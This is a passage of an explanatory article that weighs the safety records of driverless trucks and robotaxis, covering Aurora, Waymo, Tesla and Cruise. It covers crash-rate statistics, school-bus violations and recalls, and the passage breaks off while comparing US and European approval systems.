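Aurora's driverless trucks show how complicated the stages can become. The company launched in April 2025 on a single route between Dallas and Houston and later expanded to ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*. It approved night driving in July 2025. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that by October the company had driven more than 100,000 driverless miles and added a roughly 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. The fleet was still tiny, and that autumn the chief executive expected to have ten driverless trucks by the end of the year (TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025)).

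These trucks drove themselves but carried a human observer at the request of one of Aurora's partners. In its *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Aurora said that a new fleet would run without observers from the second quarter of 2026. Slightly late, in July 2026, Aurora (2026) announced that it had put this second fleet, built on International LT trucks, on the road with nobody behind the wheel. Some of its other trucks still carried observers. The truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had yet to approve operation without them, according to 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Aurora expects its Volvo trucks to begin driverless operation in early 2027.

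Removing the observer therefore depended on the truck makers' consent as well as Aurora's judgement. This probably makes the process safer, because a second company with its own reputation at risk has to agree. It also makes Aurora's record harder to interpret. A "driverless" mile with an observer aboard is better evidence than a mile with a safety driver, provided the observer doesn't intervene, but it is not quite the same as a mile in an empty truck.

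Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, and the company reports no collisions attributed to its system. Even with no collisions of any kind, that distance would rule out only crash rates above about 680 per 100 million miles. The American average for reported crashes in 2013 was 190, though this is only a rough benchmark for trucks on long motorway routes because it covers all vehicles on all types of road. The record is therefore consistent with a very safe truck and also with one that crashes three times as often as the average vehicle.

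Aurora has had to go back to testing with drivers in California, because the state requires a period of it. In August 2026, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the first permits for this testing (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Elsewhere, Aurora plans to be running 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Its busiest truck in 2025 drove nearly 18,000 miles in one month. If all 200 kept up that pace, they would still need more than six years to drive 275 million miles.

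## What does the crash record of driverless vehicles show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than a hundred times as far as Tesla's or Aurora's driverless vehicles. Most of the evidence on driverless crashes therefore concerns Waymo. On its safety website, Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash in the same places. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

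| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95 per cent |

These figures imply that Waymo had three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Human drivers would have had about 58. The result for crashes with any injury is firmer because they are more common. Waymo had about 183, and human drivers would have had about 1,024.

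### Which crashes the cars avoid

The improvement varies a great deal between types of crash. The table covers crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96 per cent |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48 per cent |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 per cent |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 per cent |
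| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82 per cent |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 per cent |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59 per cent |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82 per cent |

Intersections account for nearly half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Each front-to-rear crash involves one car that hits and one that is hit, so a car that never hit another, but was hit from behind as often as human-driven cars are, would have half the usual number of these crashes. Waymo's figure of 48 per cent is very close to that.

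The airbag figures fit this explanation, because front airbags mostly deploy in the car that hits the other. About 80 of Waymo's crashes set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, but only about 13 set one off in the Waymo car. The totals can't show whether Waymo's cars sometimes brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, so checking this requires reading the individual reports. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, using data to mid-2025, and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a vehicle failure, when a wheel came off.

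### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system or a Level 2 feature. The order is meant to give NHTSA early notice of possible defects and doesn't require companies to report mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Mileage matters because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if it drives better. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled while its crash rate per mile had fallen.

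The human figures come from state police records and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. The estimate is national and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage there.

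Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs. They do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so the city's average is 2.8. If Waymo does three-fifths of its driving there, human drivers on Waymo's mix of streets would have 4.4. A Waymo rate of 1.1 would then be 75 per cent below the right benchmark, but only 61 per cent below the city average. These numbers are invented, but the real differences are just as large, with Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes at 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

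A driverless fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. Waymo knows only its own cars' miles, so it can calculate only the second rate. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the lower number makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

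Waymo relies on police records to count serious injuries, both for its own vehicles and for the human drivers it compares them with. It requests the police report for each of its crashes that may have been serious, and counts the crash if an officer recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the outcome as unknown. Late reports could therefore add to the three crashes counted so far, and two more would reduce the improvement over human drivers from 95 to 91 per cent.

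Reports of minor crashes no longer allow a fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no injury, but a company must still report one if its own car did the hitting. No human benchmark follows the same rule, so Waymo (2025) announced that it would stop comparing its total number of crashes with that of human drivers. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records treat human drivers the same way. If a Waymo car made two other drivers swerve into each other and drove on, the comparison would not include the crash.

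### What three crashes can show

With only three serious crashes, a little luck could have changed the rate considerably. Waymo calculates the uncertainty with an exact Poisson interval, which assumes that crashes happen independently at a constant rate. If the fleet's true rate would produce μ serious crashes on average over this distance, the chance of three or fewer is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6)

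The chance of three or fewer serious crashes falls to 2.5 per cent when μ, the expected number, is 8.77, which is the upper end of the 95 per cent interval. The lower end is 0.62, where the chance of three or more is 2.5 per cent. Dividing both by 271.3 million miles gives a range of about 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles.

Even the upper end of the interval is 85 per cent below the human benchmark of 0.21, so chance alone can't explain the difference. Waymo describes the result as 20 times fewer serious crashes, but three crashes are too few to establish a precise multiple. They are consistent with anything from about six to about 90 times fewer. The interval also accounts only for chance, and not for a benchmark that was too high or a software change that made recent miles different from earlier ones.

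The figures for single cities are even weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, which it reports as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet just as dangerous would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

In its previous update, Waymo (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction in serious crashes over 220 million miles, which also implies about three such crashes. The cars seem to have driven another 50 million miles since then without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about ten over that distance.

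### Who else has checked?

Kusano and other Waymo researchers published the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently in a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main results as 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer at intersections. Other experts reviewed the paper before publication, but reviewers normally check the reasoning and don't collect the data again. Waymo publishes the report number of each crash it counts, so anyone can compare its crash totals with NHTSA's files, but nobody outside the company can check the mileage in the same way.

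Insurance claims are a partly separate source, because the people who suffer the damage decide whether to claim. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study of claims over 3.8 million Waymo miles. As Waymo summarises it, property damage claims were 76 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. This research is better described as joint work than as an outside check, because Swiss Re worked with Waymo on it and three of the first study's six authors also wrote some of Waymo's own crash comparisons.

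The most independent analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses NHTSA's crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates, crashes off public roads and incidents that were not real crashes. The researchers judged for themselves which of the remaining 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving with nobody at the wheel.

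Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, but its own researchers made the decisions that most affect the result.

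The IIHS figures also vary more between cities. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo has pointed out that California's police records miss many crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. That may explain part of the San Francisco result, but Los Angeles is also in California and had a much larger reduction. Perhaps dense traffic causes many small collisions that even a carefully driven car can't avoid. The differences between cities are a reason to distrust any single percentage for Waymo as a whole.

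### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. New cars with automatic braking would be a fairer comparison. The later Swiss Re study compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Together with the figures for all cars, this implies that newer cars have about 14 per cent fewer property damage claims than average and 20 per cent fewer injury claims. If the human rate of injury crashes were also 20 per cent lower, Waymo's reduction in those crashes would fall from 82 to about 78 per cent.

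Nobody has a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. To match Waymo, they would have to be in injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable difference, since so many crashes begin with someone else's mistake.

Another objection is that an empty car has nobody in it to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but it is less complete for the rare serious ones, where an empty seat may sometimes have prevented an injury.

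Waymo's results also depend on where its cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five service areas, none of which gets appreciable snow. The company has too few freeway miles to compare separately. Freeways have no pedestrians or crossing traffic, so the large gains at intersections would matter little there, and collisions are likely to happen at higher speeds. The 95 per cent figure therefore can't be assumed to hold on a freeway in winter.

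### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has counted can have been fatal. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles is 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the American death rate of 1.09 that RAND used. The best estimate of Waymo's fatal crash rate could therefore reach the national average only if all three crashes were fatal.

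That isn't enough to conclude that the cars are less deadly. If all three crashes were fatal, the true rate could be as high as 3.2 per 100 million miles. Even if none were, the record would fall just short of ruling out a rate equal to the national average, because doing so takes about 275 million miles without a death. The national average is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes.

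A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since similar crashes cause both. But there have been so few deaths that investigators can learn more from how each one happened than from the total. A fatal crash counts the same in Waymo's record whether a speeding driver hits the back of a waiting Waymo or a Waymo drives into a pedestrian, but only the second would be strong evidence of a fault in the driving software.

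### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Nearly two months later, Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) counted only one car without a monitor. In September, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026). By October, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) put the number of Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000.

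Companies report many crashes that no ordinary driver would. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cited Electrek's estimate that Tesla had one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. If 22 per cent of those crashes would have been reported to the police, as in the IIHS sample, there were about three, or 3.9 per million miles, which is close to the human rate of 4.06. This correction is rough, because the reporting rules changed in 2025 and three crashes are too few to give a reliable rate. Tesla's monitors may also have prevented other crashes.

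In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that the company's unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted about three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Both may be right, since *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) found two crashes in the reports for mid-June to mid-July, and in both a human driver had hit a stationary Tesla.

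By the end of September, Tesla's cars had travelled nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or about 2 million miles, without a driver (苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes by then, 15 of them in August and September, and another 19 with a monitor aboard. One of the 24 involved an injury that led to a hospital visit. This was probably the Dallas incident described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car drove over a pothole at 29 miles per hour and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

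One injury crash in 2 million miles is a low rate, but the 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.25 in Austin and 1.95 in Phoenix, and it would be different for the streets Tesla serves. The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported that Tesla often limits its service to outlying areas, where human drivers probably crash less than they do downtown. Human drivers would be expected to have about 0.4 serious-injury crashes in 2 million miles, so the absence of any in Tesla's record does not show that it is safer. Tesla would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than the benchmark of 0.21 per million miles.

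The Cybercab has an even shorter record. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the car's first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that only four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour. The two crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard, so the total of eight covers both driverless service and testing.

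For most of the first year, outsiders could not make such distinctions because Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes. In May 2026, *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) covered the first two of the five collisions under remote driving, which newly unredacted reports had revealed. Both had been in the federal data for months, but the public version did not show that a person had been in control.

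### Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese companies

IIHS also identified ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles and 50 involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo had 89, including those with a safety driver. These counts can't be used to rank the three companies on safety, because only Waymo has published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Zoox's cars may have had few crashes because they were very safe or because they drove very little.

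Chinese companies such as Baidu also run driverless taxis. NHTSA's order doesn't cover their driving in China, so their crashes there are missing from the data behind all these comparisons. To make the same comparisons for them, researchers would need reports of individual crashes, the driverless mileage and a benchmark for human drivers in the same Chinese cities. A company's announcement of a low crash count can't replace that data, particularly if the company also decides which crashes to count.

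### What carries over from Waymo to other companies

Waymo's record shows that cars can drive tens of millions of miles on busy city streets with nobody at the wheel and injure far fewer people than average human drivers would. This is evidence against the claim that removing the driver must make cars more dangerous.

Waymo's crash record doesn't show that another company's cars are safe, because they may have different sensors, software and remote staff. Having the same SAE level doesn't make them equally safe, since the level specifies only who is supposed to do the driving. Waymo's record also may not carry over when it moves to freeways or snowy cities, although the company and much of its engineering stay the same.

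A competitor that drives on the same streets can use the same human benchmark, and it should also expect other drivers to keep rear-ending its cars. The main thing it lacks is mileage. If Tesla's 1,000 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 14 million miles in less than four months. Outsiders could then start to judge whether the fleet causes more serious injuries than human drivers, if Tesla publishes where the cars drove and what happened in each crash. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the present system of data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

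## Which failures do crash rates miss?

Crash rates leave out any mistake that doesn't end in a collision. A car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off, or holds up an ambulance, adds nothing to its company's crash figures unless it hits something. Crash rates are also averages over past miles, so they give little warning of a fault that could affect a whole fleet on the same day.

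### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a news report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

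By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

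In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a single software release. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this before the release, so a test of it alone would probably have missed the problem.

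On October 30, Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. On December 10, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall is a formal report to NHTSA that a defect exists and that the company is repairing it. The cars don't have to go to a garage, and Waymo had finished this repair three weeks before it filed. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

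The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to the district, which also reported another incident on December 1, two weeks after the last car received the fix. The AI Incident Database quotes the district's conclusion that the changes "did not resolve the issue". Education Week (2026) reported that the district also told its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop.

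A remote assistant contributed to the best-documented incident, on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a wide street in Austin. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth driver passed while it waited for an answer. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by a fifth human driver.

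The software had stopped correctly and sent the right question to a person, who answered it incorrectly. A repair to the fault in the August release could therefore have worked as Waymo described and still not have prevented this violation. The NTSB has also looked into an incident on March 25, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the problem. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

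The fact that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software repair doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the period after it is much longer. About eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the repair, and about 40 school weeks have passed since. If NHTSA counted 10 incidents before the repair, 11 after it would mean the weekly rate fell by 78 per cent, and 50 would mean the rate didn't change. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

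The lack of collisions in the 25 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta is weak evidence of safety. If each violation carried the same risk of hitting a child, 25 without a collision would rule out only a risk above about 11 per cent per violation, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The real risk is probably far lower, since Waymo says the cars could still detect children and brake for them, but the crash record can't show how much lower.

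Human drivers pass school buses too, as five of them did on January 12. Waymo told Axios in December 2025 that it believed its update had made its cars better than humans in these situations, which may be true. Koopman expects people to compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time anyway, because the averages will take years to learn. That is reasonable here because a violation by one Waymo car is a warning that every car with the same software could make the same mistake, while a ticket for one of the five human drivers does nothing about the other four.

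### How fast to drive past a school

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, turned into the next street and hit a nine-year-old girl. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle, crossed in front of it and hurried out from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

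Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. It estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6, so if the estimate is right, the car's quick braking probably spared her a worse injury.

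The comparison assumes that the human starts at the same speed as the car, as Waymo's release tests do. Koopman told Axios that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off before any emergency, or taken another route. Robotics researcher Missy Cummings asked Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she ran out.

Waymo's own figures support Koopman. A car that slows from 17 to 6 miles per hour could have stopped in the same distance from about 15.9 miles per hour (√(17² − 6²), from the braking formula v²/2a). At 15 miles per hour, with the same response, the Waymo car would have stopped before the place where it hit her. The speed limit rose from 15 to 25 about 40 feet (12 metres) before that place, so the car was well under the limit, and many human drivers would have been going faster. But the limit was a poor guide to a safe speed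 on a street full of children and waiting cars.

A count of injury crashes treats this collision the same way whether the car hit the girl at 6 miles per hour or at 14, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of the car's braking. It also can't show whether the car should have slowed down earlier. NHTSA is investigating that question and says in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it will examine whether the car used appropriate caution and how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools. The NTSB is investigating separately, and its preliminary findings from March 2026 don't give a cause.

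### What the Cruise car did after it stopped

A crash on October 2, 2023 ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, and stopped with her underneath it. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

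Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions, which is often safer than stopping in a lane. But the software had wrongly classified this crash as a side impact and had lost track of the woman, so pulling over, which was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, added to her injuries. A human driver who had just hit someone would normally look for them before moving the car.

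Cruise staff met officials over the following days and played them a video of the crash, or tried to when a poor internet connection interfered, but did not tell them about the second movement. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere.

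The consequences continued for more than a year. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. It also admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

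In a crash count, this was one pedestrian injury in a collision that a human had started. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so even an accurate crash rate could not have given much warning. Regulators needed to know how the car had behaved after the first impact, and Cruise failed to tell them.

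### In the way of an ambulance

A driverless car can also harm people who are nowhere near it. Suppose a fleet delays ten ambulances on their way to patients in cardiac arrest, and each delay reduces the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. On average, two more patients would die, but road safety statistics would not include them because they weren't in a crash. These numbers are invented, and nobody publishes real ones.

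Driverless cars have also obstructed responders in emergencies smaller than the San Francisco power failure. Officials there have described them driving through crime scenes or getting in the way of fire crews and paramedics, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Human drivers block emergency vehicles too, but a firefighter can usually tell them to move. If the car is empty, the firefighter has to contact the company, or move the car by hand if the company has provided a way to do it.

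A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July 2026 would require companies to give emergency crews standard instructions and a 24-hour hotline. It would also let officials keep driverless cars out of an emergency zone by marking it on a digital map. Waymo supports the bill, and San Francisco's fire chief said the city already had many of these measures in place. The digital map should work well for a parade or a long fire, but it will probably help less in the first minutes of an emergency, when somebody has to mark the zone while the crews are busy. An earlier Mullin bill would require companies to report sudden stops and obstruction of emergency crews, which would at least make it possible to measure the problem.

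### Stuck inside a stopped car

A driverless car usually stops when it can't safely continue, but stopping can leave its passengers in danger. If it stops in a fast lane, they have to either wait in the car or walk through traffic. People outside the car may also put them at risk. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and pressed the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed stopped because they were in its way, so she couldn't leave.

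A human taxi driver might have reversed, or edged forward until the men moved. Waymo's staff can speak to a passenger and call the police, but they can't drive the car away. Companies can't solve this by programming cars to push through people who block them, because the software would have to distinguish an attacker from a confused pedestrian. It might be safer to let the car look for a way out behind it, or avoid stopping where others could easily trap it. Crash figures don't record these situations, however frightening they are for the passenger, unless a collision follows.

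### One fault in every car

When one human driver is tired or looking at a phone, drivers elsewhere are no more likely to crash. Bad weather and public holidays affect many drivers at once, but each still responds differently. Driverless cars from one company usually run the same software, so if one car handles a situation badly, the others probably will too. In its recall report on the school-bus fault, Waymo put the share of affected cars with the defect at 100 per cent.

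Shared faults don't have to change the average number of crashes, but they change how much the number varies. Suppose each of n cars has a probability p of crashing on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between any two cars, which is 0 if they crash independently and 1 if they always crash together. The variance of the daily number of crashes is

n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

For 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large as it would be if the cars were independent.

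In an extreme example with invented numbers, each of two 1,000-car fleets averages ten serious crashes a year. The first fleet has human drivers, who crash independently. The cars in the second share their software, and their only serious crashes happen about once in ten years, when an unusual event triggers a fault and 100 of them crash on the same day.

| | Independent drivers | Shared software |
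|---|---|---|
| Average serious crashes per year | 10 | 10 |
| Serious crashes in a typical year | About 10 | 0 |
| Likely worst day in ten years | 2 crashes | 100 crashes |
| Chance of no serious crashes in five years | Almost zero | 61 per cent |

The second fleet is worse in practice, because no city has enough ambulances for 100 serious crashes at once. It will also probably look much safer until the bad day. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet will cover 250 million miles in five years, probably without a serious crash. The usual formula would then rule out a rate above about 1.2 serious crashes per 100 million miles, even though the true long-run rate is 20. The formula fails because it assumes crashes happen independently.

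No real fleet is like this, because driverless cars also have ordinary crashes that don't affect the rest of the fleet. But the San Francisco power failure, in which the cars stalled instead of crashing, showed that the second pattern is possible. A company can limit the danger by installing new software on a few cars first. This works for faults that appear within days, such as braking too hard, but not for a fault that only an earthquake would reveal.

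### One repair for every car

Defenders of driverless fleets reply that shared software makes repairs easier too. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in the last affected car 18 days after deciding on it. No taxi company could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly, and some would go back to their old habits. Repairs have satisfied regulators before. In July 2025, NHTSA closed a 14-month investigation that began with 22 reports of Waymo cars behaving unexpectedly, 17 of them involving collisions. The agency cited two recalls among its reasons, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

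I think this reply is strong for faults that a company can detect and understand, but weaker for the time before it does. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven 16 million miles in the eight weeks it took Waymo to find and repair the school-bus fault. The update system also delivered that fault, and a hurried repair could introduce another. That is a reason to install repairs gradually, as Waymo did, even though some cars then keep the old fault longer.

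While engineers work on a repair, the company can keep its cars away from situations they handle badly. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. It reported that every affected car already had an interim remedy (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The next month, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Waymo had not finished a repair for that fault, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to NHTSA.

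The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction around its schools for a few hours a day. In November 2025, Waymo could reasonably have believed that its software fix made this unnecessary. After the incident on December 1, it had much less reason to believe so, and keeping its cars away from school buses until it knew whether the fix worked would have been worth losing some rides.

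## Who has to be convinced before the supervisor leaves?

The Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses, and Waymo could refuse. Some authorities can stop a driverless service, but they act at different times. In the EU and Britain, an authority must approve the vehicle before it carries anyone without a supervisor. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets federal standards, and the regulator can investigate afterwards.

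### One robotaxi under two systems

Suppose a company has built a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The car passes parked vans at a speed that is safe when its computer's delay is average but not when the delay is at its longest, and nobody at the company has noticed.

Under type approval, the European system, the company needs a government authority's approval before putting the car into service. The authority's engineers audit how the company manages safety, read the safety case and can run their own tests. If one of them asks which delay the braking figures assume, the company has to lower the speed to get approval, but otherwise the car is approved and goes onto the road with the fault.

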